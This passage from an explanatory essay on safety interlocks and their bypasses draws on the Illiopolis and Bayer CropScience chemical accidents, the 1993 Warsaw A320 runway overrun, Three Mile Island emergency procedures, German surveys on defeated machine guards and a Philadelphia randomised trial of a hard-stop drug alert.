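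The plant could also have given up the emergency transfer, removed the hose and kept the simple interlock. A runaway batch would then have vented toxic, flammable gas through the relief device to the atmosphere instead of into the reactor building. Whether this ban would have been better depends on how often operators needed the emergency transfer and how well it worked, and the CSB gives no figures for either. If emergencies were rare and the relief device reliable, the ban may have been the best choice.

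### Nine seconds on the runway at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. A passenger and one of the two pilots died. The aircraft could slow down using ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift), thrust reversers (which direct engine thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. The spoilers and reversers could cause a crash if they deployed fully in flight, so the aircraft's computers kept them locked until it was on the ground. The computers inferred this from the main landing gear, which has a left and a right leg. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, lists the conditions for unlocking the spoilers and reversers.

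| Device | Condition for working |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes (primary mode) | The wheels on both legs are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer |

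The crew had heard reports of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and came in about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The wind was shifting as a storm front passed, and now also pushed the aircraft from behind.

The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Because of the extra speed, the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Meanwhile, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, found they did not work, and asked his colleague to help. The spoilers and reversers unlocked once the left leg compressed, and the wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. Water covered the runway, and the tyres were probably sliding on it (aquaplaning) from early in the landing. This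 may explain why the wheel-speed conditions did not release the spoilers or brakes sooner. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck the embankment 90 metres later.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the lockout's effect. The crew moved the reverser levers to full at about 1,112 metres, five seconds before the devices unlocked. Between the left leg's touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed at an average of 1.9 m/s². If it had slowed at that rate from the moment the crew selected reverse, it would have left the runway at about 49 knots, with less than half the kinetic energy than it actually did. From the first touch of the right leg, the same rate would have stopped it just before the end. The estimate assumes that the tyres would have gripped equally well at higher speeds, which is doubtful on a wet runway.

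The lockout was only part of the cause. The Main Commission primarily blamed the crew, who continued the landing with too much tailwind and speed when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It concluded that the aircraft's design had also limited their use of the brakes.

The Illiopolis interlock measured pressure correctly, but pressure was the wrong thing to measure. The Airbus interlock was right to depend on whether the aircraft was on the ground, but it detected the landing late. Its conditions were hardest to meet when the crew most needed the devices, because high speed kept weight off the landing gear and water kept the wheels from spinning up. A robotaxi has made a similar error by detecting its own state incorrectly.

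Requiring both legs to be compressed makes the reversers less likely to unlock in flight but more likely to be wrongly blocked on the runway. If compression of either leg had been enough, the reversers could have unlocked when the right leg touched down, but a single faulty switch could also have unlocked them in flight. An aircraft spends hours in the air and only seconds with one leg on the runway, so it is reasonable to guard more heavily against unlocking in flight. But the A320 gave the crew no way to correct a wrong block.

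The Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override that would let crews use the spoilers and reversers even when the conditions were not met. An override might not have helped at Warsaw, because the crew wrongly believed that both legs were on the runway. They would have had to work out that the lockout was the problem and then find the override within a few seconds. An override that worked in the air could also let a crew deploy the reversers by mistake, much as the emergency hose let an operator empty the wrong reactor.

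### How often workers defeat machine guards

The bypass at Illiopolis was official, but factory workers often improvise their own. A common safeguard is a switch that stops a machine when its door opens. The switch has a separate metal key, or actuator, fixed to the door. Workers can defeat the safeguard by unscrewing the actuator from the door and leaving it in the switch, so the machine runs even with the door open.

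German accident insurers studied how workers defeat safeguards in metalworking. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed 940 people, about two-thirds of them safety inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had defeated almost 37% of protective devices, permanently or from time to time. The company specialists put the figure at just under a third. Inspectors also filled in questionnaires on 202 machines with defeated safeguards. Disabling a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases the worker did not have to make or buy anything.

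A later survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, covered many industries. Its 839 respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest, according to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). More than half thought the practice had declined over the previous ten years.

The two surveys do not show how large any decline was, because the first asked about devices in metalworking and the second about machines in all sectors. In the wood and metal industries, respondents to the second survey put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 39.6%. Both surveys' percentages are estimates by people with an interest in safety, not counts from inspections. The second survey recruited partly through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people who had seen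 the problem. Even if the true figures were half as large, workers would still be defeating safeguards on more than one machine in eight.

The harm is harder to measure because Germany's official accident statistics do not record whether anyone had defeated a safeguard. Experts attribute about a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021). EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports an estimate of about 10,000 resulting injuries a year in Germany.

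### Wrong blocks and convenience

A worker may defeat a safeguard because it blocks a necessary task and the machine offers no safe way to do it. The designer then needs to change the rule. If the worker defeats the safeguard because the safe way is slower or more awkward, enforcement or a more convenient design may be enough.

Apfeld and colleagues found that workers had defeated safeguards on 100 machines in their sample during automatic operation, the normal production mode. Workers sometimes have to reach into a machine in this mode to clear a fault or make an adjustment, and 60 of the 100 machines had no safe provision for such work. In special modes such as setup and programming, 63 of 82 machines had none. By these counts, most of the defeated safeguards were blocking work that the designer had not provided for. Elsewhere, the study puts the share of machines with no safe solution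 much lower, at about 30 to 40%, and does not reconcile the figures.

Other answers point more to convenience. Of the reasons the study's 940 general respondents gave for why people defeat safeguards, 43% concerned saving time, pressure to work faster or raising output. Of the answers about specific machines, about a quarter were that defeating the safeguard made work faster, and just over 9% were that the work required it. But these explanations can overlap, since a worker whose machine has no safe mode for clearing a jam also saves time by defeating the guard. In the later DGUV survey, respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults most often, followed by setup and repair. Many of these jobs require workers to watch the machine move. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article based on information from the insurers, attributes most cases to protective designs that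 do not suit how people operate the machine.

An inspector can't tell which explanation applies just from seeing that a machine has an official safe mode, because that mode may not work for the task. On some computer-controlled lathes, the setup mode limits the spindle to speeds too low for sanding a workpiece, so workers sand in automatic mode with the guard bypassed.

Bypassing a guard is still dangerous when the machine has no safe mode for the task. A guard that prevents a worker from adjusting a moving tool overblocks, because the adjustment is necessary, but the tool can still injure the worker. The remedy is a rule with more states, such as a mode in which the door can be open while the machine runs slowly enough for the task to be safe. Some workers in the German study asked for such modes.

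Wrong blocks also lead people to remove correct ones. When workers had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they left it defeated in automatic operation in 69% of cases, although they could nearly always have restored it quickly. A guard that is wrong during setup may then give no protection during production, when it would have been right. (Users of coding agents may similarly switch off permission checks altogether.)

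Experience may then reinforce the habit. On a six-point scale, operators rated the danger from defeated safeguards at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The study suggests that operators come to regard the practice as safe because usually nothing happens. In a reversal of the hot stove effect, workers who bypass a guard every day see many harmless uses and may never see the rare accident.

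Managers influence the practice too. In the later survey, about half of the respondents knew of a superior who was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. The comparison cannot show that tolerance caused the accidents. For example, small firms tolerate bypassing more often and may differ in other ways.

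### A correct block at Bayer CropScience

At a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, operators bypassed an interlock that was correctly keeping a feed valve shut. The plant made methomyl, an insecticide, and destroyed leftover methomyl in a vessel of hot solvent called the residue treater. The solvent had to be at about 135 °C for the methomyl to break down as fast as it arrived. In cooler solvent, methomyl would build up and could later react all at once. The interlock therefore kept the valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, and a second interlock required the liquid to be circulating.

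The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes a restart of the unit on 28 August 2008, after a long shutdown. The startup procedure required staff to fill the vessel with solvent and heat it, but they had not done so. The control-room operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them usually did, and began feeding methomyl into the nearly empty vessel at about 4 a.m. Computer programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Because of faults elsewhere in the unit, the feed contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the normal 22% or so. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m., killing two employees.

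Both interlocks were designed to prevent this situation. Bypassing the temperature interlock required a password that the control-room operators were not supposed to have, but they bypassed it anyway. The CSB added in its announcement of the findings that staff had bypassed the interlock during earlier operations with managers' knowledge.

The staff were under pressure to get the recovery system running because they were using up fresh solvent faster than expected. Operators told investigators that they expected little methomyl in the system so early in a startup. The CSB considers this the likely reason they skipped the sampling that would have revealed the excess. The operator at Illiopolis probably believed that his reactor contained only wash water. People who are wrong about a system's state may see a correct block as a nuisance or a fault, so their judgement is a poor safeguard on a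 bypass.

### Rules for a controlled bypass

If a rule sometimes blocks a needed action, an organisation can provide a bypass and control its use. For interlocks in chemical plants, the CSB cites 1993 guidance in which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, calls for a formal policy, a check that the method of bypassing is appropriate, monitoring of the process during the bypass, a time limit, and records that reach everyone affected. A standard handbook from 1996 adds physical or electronic controls such as keyed switches and passwords. After the explosion at Illiopolis, Formosa's other three US PVC plants began requiring a permit signed by a manager, alternative safeguards during the bypass, and a new review every 24 hours.

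| Control | What it guards against | Case in which it was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Permit from a second person | Someone acting alone on a wrong belief | Operators at Illiopolis used the hose without asking, in February and April 2004 |
| Time limit | A bypass that outlasts its purpose | Workers left 69% of safeguards defeated for particular tasks disabled in automatic operation |
| Visible indication | Other people relying on protection that is not there | Operators upstairs at Illiopolis did not know about the bypass |
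| Physical key | Use without permission | Anyone at Illiopolis could connect the hose |

Each control can fail if people follow it without checking the system's state. In May 2005, a cleaning operator at Formosa's plant in Delaware City needed two keys to unlock a reactor's drain valves but held only one. The control-room operator handed over the other, as the procedure required, but stayed in the control room and didn't check which reactor would be drained. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, unlocked both valves and drained it, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. A key that fitted only the intended reactor, or a second person at the valve, might have prevented the release.

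A permit also takes time. Borden did not require supervisors to witness a bypass, because they might not arrive quickly enough in an emergency. A manager's signature is practical for planned maintenance, but it may come too late for an overheating reactor, and it would have been useless at Warsaw. A key at the control panel, with an alarm that sounds when someone uses it, would be faster but would be a weaker check.

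The bypass can also be narrower. The emergency hose at Illiopolis opened the valve regardless of the reactor's state. A better design might have overridden the pressure condition but still kept the valve closed while the drain was open. The operator could then have made the emergency transfer without being able to empty the reactor onto the floor.

Records of bypasses can help designers correct the rule. Apfeld and colleagues found that secret bypassing hides faults in a machine's design, because nobody complains to the manufacturer as long as workers can clear a jam by defeating the guard. They recommended that companies log and count such interventions. A log that recorded the reason for each authorised bypass and the state of the equipment would show how often a rule blocks needed work and under what conditions.

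## Three Mile Island and procedures based on the state of the plant

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling water to a reactor that was losing water through a stuck valve. Like the interlock at Illiopolis, they relied on a single reading, the water level in one tank. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely. The rule was sound in normal operation, but following it during a leak uncovered the core.

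The official inquiry does not trace that rule to an earlier accident. However, the orders the regulator issued within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident were incident-derived rules, and the regulator reversed one of them less than four months later.

### A tank that filled while the reactor lost water

In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat from the core to steam generators, and high pressure keeps this water from boiling. The pressuriser is a tank connected to the reactor's water circuit, and it holds water with steam above it. Steam compresses easily, so it limits pressure changes when the water expands or shrinks. If water fills the whole tank, which operators call "going solid", there is no steam to do this, so pressure becomes hard to control and may damage the system.

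The operators also used the level in this tank to judge how much water the reactor held. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. Staff assumed that if the pressurizer held enough water, the core was covered.

At 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated and expanded, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. The reactor shut down eight seconds after the pumps stopped, though its fuel kept producing heat. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, found in 1979 that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the light meant that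 the valve had closed.

As water and steam escaped, the pressure fell until water in the reactor began to boil. The steam took up space and pushed water into the pressurizer, where the level rose even though the system as a whole was losing water.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:02 a.m. | High-pressure injection, the emergency water supply, starts automatically at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute |
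| 4:05 | An operator stops one injection pump and cuts the other to less than 100 gallons a minute |
| 4:06 | Water in the reactor starts to boil, the pressurizer level rises further, and the operators begin draining water |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | The operators turn off the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking because they are pumping steam as well as water |
| 6:22 | The operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |
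| 6:48 | Up to two-thirds of the core's height is above water |
| 7:20 | The operators restart full injection, but only for 18 minutes |

The operator who cut the injection testified that the rapidly rising water level had made him think the injection was excessive and that the system would soon be completely full of water. The President's Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open. In Leveson's classification of unsafe control actions, the operators stopped a needed action too soon.

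Other readings indicated the leak. One emergency procedure treated a temperature of 200°F in the relief valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and instruments recorded 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the shift supervisor had seen readings of about 200°F during normal operation. He attributed the higher temperature to heat left over from when the valve had opened. Another procedure called for closing the backup valve at 130°F, which the pipe already exceeded in normal operation.

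Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. Their relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and they interfered with the injection. The reactor was at only 9% power, the staff closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there was no serious damage. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later described the similarity in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

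Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. One of its engineers warned in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have uncovered the core if it had happened at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company also recognised the problem more than a year before Three Mile Island. According to the President's Commission, neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do. Many incident records omit the state in which someone acted, but the Davis-Besse record included the level and pressure, so the NRC could have written a rule about the two readings together.

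### When operators may stop the injection

After the accident, the NRC set conditions for stopping emergency injection rather than forbidding operators to stop it at all. *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued on 14 April for Westinghouse reactors, based these conditions mainly on subcooling, which is how far the water's temperature is below its boiling point at the current pressure. If subcooling is positive, the water is still liquid at the point of measurement, which operators cannot determine from the pressurizer level.

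Suppose injection has started automatically because of low pressure. The operator would apply the rule as follows:

1. Check how long injection has been running. If it is less than 20 minutes, leave it on.
2. Read the pressure and find the boiling point. At 1,000 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 545°F.
3. Read the temperature in every pipe that carries water to or from the reactor. All of them must be at least 50°F below the boiling point, so in this example at 495°F or less. If one pipe is at 500°F, leave injection on.
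4. If every reading passes, stop injection and keep watching. If the margin falls below 50°F and the operator cannot restore it, start injection again.

Operators could also stop high-pressure injection once both low-pressure injection pumps had delivered a steady flow for 20 minutes. The NRC limited how long injection could run and how far it could cool the water, because cold water at high pressure can crack a reactor vessel.

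At Three Mile Island, the operator cut the injection after about two and a half minutes, so he would not have met the first condition. A minute later the water was boiling, which left no margin for the third. The pressurizer level is not among the conditions, so a nearly full pressurizer would not have justified stopping the injection.

As the landing at Warsaw showed, requiring two readings at once can also block a needed action. Some Westinghouse plants started injection automatically only when both the pressure and the level in the pressurizer were low. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the level is high, so injection would not have started automatically. The NRC ordered these plants to start injection on low pressure alone. A needless start usually does much less harm than a missing one, so it makes sense to require less evidence to start injection than to stop it.

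The fixed 20 minutes did not last. The NRC met with reactor makers and plant owners, and all the participants agreed that the rule did not need an arbitrary running time (NRC, *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979*, 1979). The makers had each proposed different conditions for stopping. The NRC wanted one set of conditions for every plant, as simple as possible, that could never mislead an operator about how much water the reactor held. The meeting ended without agreement on those conditions.

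Later procedures still used the pressurizer level, but alongside other readings. *EOP-8*, a US plant's emergency procedure, warns that the level may be inaccurate when steam forms in the reactor, and pairs the level with subcooling. *SGTR with LOCA*, a procedure from the Salem plant in New Jersey, has operators watch continuously for a loss of subcooling or a pressurizer level they cannot maintain.

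### Two opposite orders about the coolant pumps

The main coolant pumps drive water through the core. At Three Mile Island, the core was damaged after the operators turned these pumps off. In its April bulletin, the NRC therefore told plants to keep at least one or two of them running, depending on the design, whenever emergency injection started.

The three American reactor makers then calculated the effects of leaks of different sizes. In some small leaks, running pumps keep pushing liquid water out through the hole. If the pumps later stop, for example in a power cut, too little water may be left to cover the core. On 26 July, the NRC issued *IE Bulletin Nos. 79-05C & 79-06C* (1979), which reversed its earlier instruction and ordered plants to stop all the pumps immediately when there were signs of a leak.

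The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Advanced Manual*, a training text, gives figures for a hole three inches across. If the pumps stop between 575 and 650 seconds after the leak begins, the metal around the fuel gets hotter than the 2,200°F limit. If they stop before then, or never stop, it stays below the limit. Leaving them on would be safe if they were certain to keep running, but nobody can guarantee the power supply during an accident, and stopping them early avoids the dangerous period.

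The July order was also too broad, because the pumps help in most accidents that are not leaks of this kind. By October, the NRC and the makers had agreed that operators needed more time to work out whether there was a leak. In 1983, the NRC asked each plant to set criteria so that operators would stop the pumps in leaks that required it but keep them running in other accidents.

In Westinghouse's version, operators stop the coolant pumps only when at least one high-pressure injection pump is working and can deliver water to the reactor, and a measured value, such as pressure or subcooling, has reached a set limit. If injection is not working, operators leave the coolant pumps on regardless of that value, because the pumps are then helping to cool the core. The limit allows for instrument error, and operators use a different limit when heat and steam inside the containment building around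 the reactor make the instruments less accurate.

It took about four years to go from an order based on one accident to a rule that suited several kinds of accident. The engineers did not have to wait for another accident to correct the first order, because they could calculate what the pumps would do in plant states that had never occurred.

### From naming the accident to reading the plant

Before 1979, emergency procedures were event-based. Each one dealt with a particular starting event, such as a broken pipe, so operators had to identify the event before they could choose a procedure.

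*La conduite incidentelle et accidentelle*, a history by France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR, explains why adding more procedures could not easily fix this. Three Mile Island combined a stuck valve, a temporary loss of water to the steam generators, and a loss of injection caused by the operators' misunderstanding. If every such combination had its own procedure, operators would have found it practically impossible to choose the right one. Event-based procedures also gave operators no way to revise their first diagnosis if the plant did not behave as expected.

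Symptom-based procedures tell operators how to respond to measured values, such as pressure and subcooling, whether or not they know the cause. Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance* dates the first revision of the company's emergency response guidelines to 1983 and describes a symptom-based format as a current requirement.

The French state-oriented approach (*approche par états*) does this more systematically. The electricity company EDF and the reactor builder Framatome reasoned that accidents can unfold in countless ways, but a reactor can be in only a limited number of physical states. They grouped the measurements into six functions:

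- control of the nuclear reaction
- the amount of water in the reactor circuit
- removal of heat from that circuit
- the integrity of the steam generators
- the amount of water in the steam generators
- the integrity of the containment

The crew assesses these functions, follows the strategy for the current state, and then assesses them again. For example, if the reactor circuit has lost too much water, the crew first restores the level to at least the pipes leaving the reactor, then cools the plant at 56°C an hour. If the plant only needs to shut down for repairs, they cool it at 14 or 28°C an hour. They can switch strategies without knowing how the plant reached its current state.

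EDF first used the approach as a backup to its event-based procedures. After an emergency shutdown, a safety engineer repeatedly checked the state of the plant, working separately from the operators and without relying on their diagnosis. The engineer could tell them to abandon their procedure if, for example, water leaving the core was hotter than 350°C. In 1990, the first reactors at Penly and Golfech started up with a wider set of state-oriented procedures.

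### Evidence from simulators and plants

EDF tested its new procedures on a full-scale simulator. *Design and validation of state based accident control instructions* (1988) reports that operators quickly gained confidence in the procedures and successfully handled about 80 scenarios, more than 60 of which combined several accidents or failures. These results suggest that crews could use the procedures in complicated accidents. They don't establish how much the new procedures helped, because EDF was testing its own work and its summary gives no results for crews using the old procedures.

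According to ASNR, the safety engineers' checks usually confirmed, slightly later, the main actions that the event-based procedure had already called for. In some cases of multiple failure, they added a limited action, such as isolating a steam generator. This suggests that the old procedures were often adequate for the events they covered, and that the new approach mattered most in unusual combinations of failures.

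A real test came on 26 February 1980 at Crystal River 3 in Florida, when an electrical fault opened the relief valve and made about 70% of one set of plant instruments fail or read inaccurately. Injection started automatically. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10*, the operator correctly decided that he did not have enough information to justify stopping it. The pressurizer filled completely, a safety valve opened, and about 43,000 gallons (160,000 litres) of water spilled into the containment.

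The plant had gone solid, the condition the operators at Three Mile Island had feared, but the core stayed cool. The stopping rule had overblocked, which resulted in a large spill. In a letter on the event, the NRC staff credited the training and procedures introduced after Three Mile Island with "material assistance", but acknowledged that their effect was hard to measure. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had cut back injection with the valve stuck open, but the crew at Crystal River did not. The new rule was meant to produce this difference, though three events are too few to measure its effect.

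At the Ginna plant in New York, continued injection did harm. On 25 January 1982, according to an NRC summary, a tube burst in a steam generator, and reactor water leaked into the side that makes steam. Other NRC reviewers found that continued injection had overfilled the steam generator and opened its safety valve. The plant released a small amount of radioactive material. With a burst tube, the operators needed to stop injection in time while keeping the core covered. After the accident, the NRC called for the criteria for both stopping and restarting injection to include a subcooling margin, and for guidance on a burst tube combined with a steam bubble in the reactor circuit.

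### Instruments, length and unforeseen states

Procedures based on measurements need the right instruments. EDF's smaller, 900-megawatt reactors at first had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so the designers had to group together some states that the operators could not tell apart. ASNR reports that these reactors received the full state-oriented procedures only from the late 1990s, after EDF fitted the gauges. The reviewers of the Ginna accident also thought that a reliable gauge of this kind would have helped significantly.

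An instrument can also mislead people who have better procedures. On 8 December 1991, Crystal River 3 was starting up when a valve on a line to the pressurizer stuck partly open, while its indicator lights showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down on low pressure. The NRC found that an operator bypassed the automatic start of the emergency systems as the pressure kept falling, and that about six minutes passed before the crew removed the bypass and injection started. Twelve years earlier, the NRC had told plants not to override these systems without good reason and not to rely on one reading when others were available.

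The procedures can also be long. *EOP-8* is 54 pages and includes notes advising operators to compare several temperature readings, because injected water can distort them. Such notes help operators avoid being misled but give them more to check during an emergency. For its newest design, the EPR at Flamanville, EDF automated the guidance that directs operators to a strategy. This reduces their work but makes the choice of strategy depend more directly on the instruments and software.

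The procedures cover only the states their designers considered. Once the core starts to melt, French crews switch to a separate guide, and responsibility passes to emergency teams. ASNR says the guide is meant to protect the containment and limit the consequences. In its safety report for a British EPR, EDF Energy bases the timing of a similar switch on either the temperature at the core's exit or the radiation level in the containment, depending on which core instruments still work.

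## A randomised trial of a near-absolute block on a drug combination

The evidence on rules for train drivers and reactor operators comes mostly from individual accidents, because nobody randomly assigned them to work with or without a rule. Hospitals can run that experiment with prescribing software by switching a rule on for some doctors and leaving it off for others. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania did this with a near-absolute block on ordering two drugs together. They measured how often the block changed prescribing and looked for patients who went without a drug they needed.

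The two drugs were warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

Some patients still need both drugs. The antibiotic also prevents Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, including some people with HIV. Penn Medicine said that about 300 patients a year received both drugs, and that the combination was sometimes warranted.

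### How the block worked

A passive alert in prescribing software displays information and requires no response. A soft stop interrupts the order but lets the doctor continue after responding, usually by giving a reason. A hard stop prevents the order or requires someone else to release it. The Philadelphia researchers called their block "nearly" hard because it had a few exceptions.

The trial began on 9 August 2006 with 1,981 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the block. The other half kept to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered the two drugs together.

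*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the exceptions. A clinician whose patient urgently needed the antibiotic could phone the pharmacy or enter prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia as the reason for the order. Clinicians entered that reason only seven times. A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic was supposed to stop the antibiotic first. The on-screen message mentioned no exception for a patient who also urgently needed warfarin, although the clinician could still bypass the software by phoning a pharmacist.

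### Effect on prescribing

After 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), the clinician did not repeat the order within ten minutes. In the control group, clinicians did not repeat 20 of the 148 orders that would have triggered the block (13.5%). The adjusted odds ratio for repeating an order was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), so the block cut the odds of a repeat by 88%, but the probability only by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. The block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the two groups still differed at the end.

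Whether a clinician repeats an order within ten minutes is a rough measure of safety. A doctor who forgot about a drug the patient needed would count as a success, while one who followed the instructions, stopped the antibiotic and promptly reordered warfarin would count as a failure. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a news report on the trial, 78 of the 83 repeated orders in the block group were for warfarin, so this second problem could be large. The measure would also miss any order that a control-group doctor cancelled after a pharmacist's call more than ten minutes later.

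### Four patients who went without treatment

The university's ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it at first questioned whether withholding the block from the control group was ethical. It eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended consequences.

These checks found four patients in the block group who did not get needed treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The board judged this serious enough to end the trial on 13 February 2007, about three weeks early.

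Strom thought the clinicians had probably got distracted partway through the order and never called the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. A busy doctor in Philadelphia had to remember to make that call, whereas operators at Illiopolis could use the bypass too easily.

Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed anyone:

- Strom and Schinnar report that the four patients' records did not indicate any "specific infectious or thrombolytic event" that the delays could have caused. By "thrombolytic" they presumably meant a blood clot.
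- Penn Medicine's announcement was that "none were harmed as a result".
- Strom told a *Wall Street Journal* blog that the block "actually hurt people", as Fierce Healthcare, a trade news site, reported.
- HealthExec quotes him as saying that the block "later caused harm".
- Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, classify the delays as unintended consequences without a detrimental outcome.

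The review of the patients' records, which is the most specific evidence, found no complication. Strom may have counted going without a needed drug as a harm in itself. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, considered the antibiotic the best drug for some serious infections and judged that waiting for it was riskier for patients than taking the combination would have been.

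### What four delays can establish

The four cases show that a block can delay needed treatment for days, even when it has exceptions. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The blocks involved 52 patients, so about 8% had a delay, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%. The researchers looked for delays likely to have been caused by the block, so there is no matching figure for the control group.

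The absence of complications is also weak evidence that such delays are safe. Even if half of such delays led to a complication, four patients in a row would avoid one about one time in 16.

The four cases also cannot show whether the block did more harm than good, because the researchers did not count the bleeds it prevented. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge this and say that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs.

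The share of orders that clinicians did not repeat was about 44 percentage points higher with the block. If the same difference applied to patients, a rough estimate is that the block kept about 23 of the 52 from taking the combination. The block then did more good than harm if one delay was, on average, less harmful than about six patients taking both drugs. If, for illustration, the combination causes a serious bleed in 5% of patients, the block would have prevented about one bleed and caused four delays, and both numbers are too small to base a policy on.

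The ethics board had to protect the participants and could stop the trial without proof of net harm. But the monthly checks recorded the delays and not any bleeds the block prevented, so the board's evidence had the same gap as an accident file. A hospital that dropped such blocks because of these four cases would be making its own incident-derived rule.

### Softer warnings and override rates

The same group also tested a soft stop on combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared this soft stop with a commercial passive alert among 1,963 clinicians.

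| Warning tested | What the clinician had to do | Order not repeated | Order not repeated in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop on warfarin with the antibiotic | Call the pharmacy, enter the one accepted reason, or stop the antibiotic | 57% (111 of 194) | 14% (20 of 148), with calls from pharmacists |
| Soft stop on warfarin with a painkiller | Respond to the alert | 25% (114 of 464) | 28% (154 of 560), with a passive alert |

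The soft stop had no detectable effect beyond that of the passive alert. The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so they do not directly compare hard and soft stops. But they suggest that requiring a response achieves little if clinicians can give one without changing the order. (Software developers can fall into a similar habit of approving every prompt from a coding agent.)

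Clinicians override most alerts, often with good reason. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care clinicians override about 90% of drug interaction warnings, and that about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the warnings are minor. At those rates, clinicians would override about 76 of every 100 warnings appropriately and 14 inappropriately. Turning all of these warnings into hard stops would prevent the 14 inappropriate overrides but also obstruct the 76 appropriate ones.

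A high override rate alone therefore does not show whether the clinicians or the alerts are at fault. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only three of 22 systematic reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. They also describe a study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. A hospital that weakens the alert its doctors override most often could be fixing the wrong one.

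Yale researchers reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of four direct comparisons, but none of the studies compared how often patients came to harm under each. Of ten studies that covered users' experience, three found that clinicians disliked hard stops and worked around them. In one, clinicians avoided a form for chemotherapy notes because it contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected clinicians of entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. False data also makes the patient's record less reliable for other rules and other doctors.

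*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US government health agency AHRQ, concludes that the net benefit of alerts is hard to estimate because researchers usually measure benefits and harms in different studies. The Philadelphia trial was unusual in looking for both, but it measured the benefit only as a change in orders.

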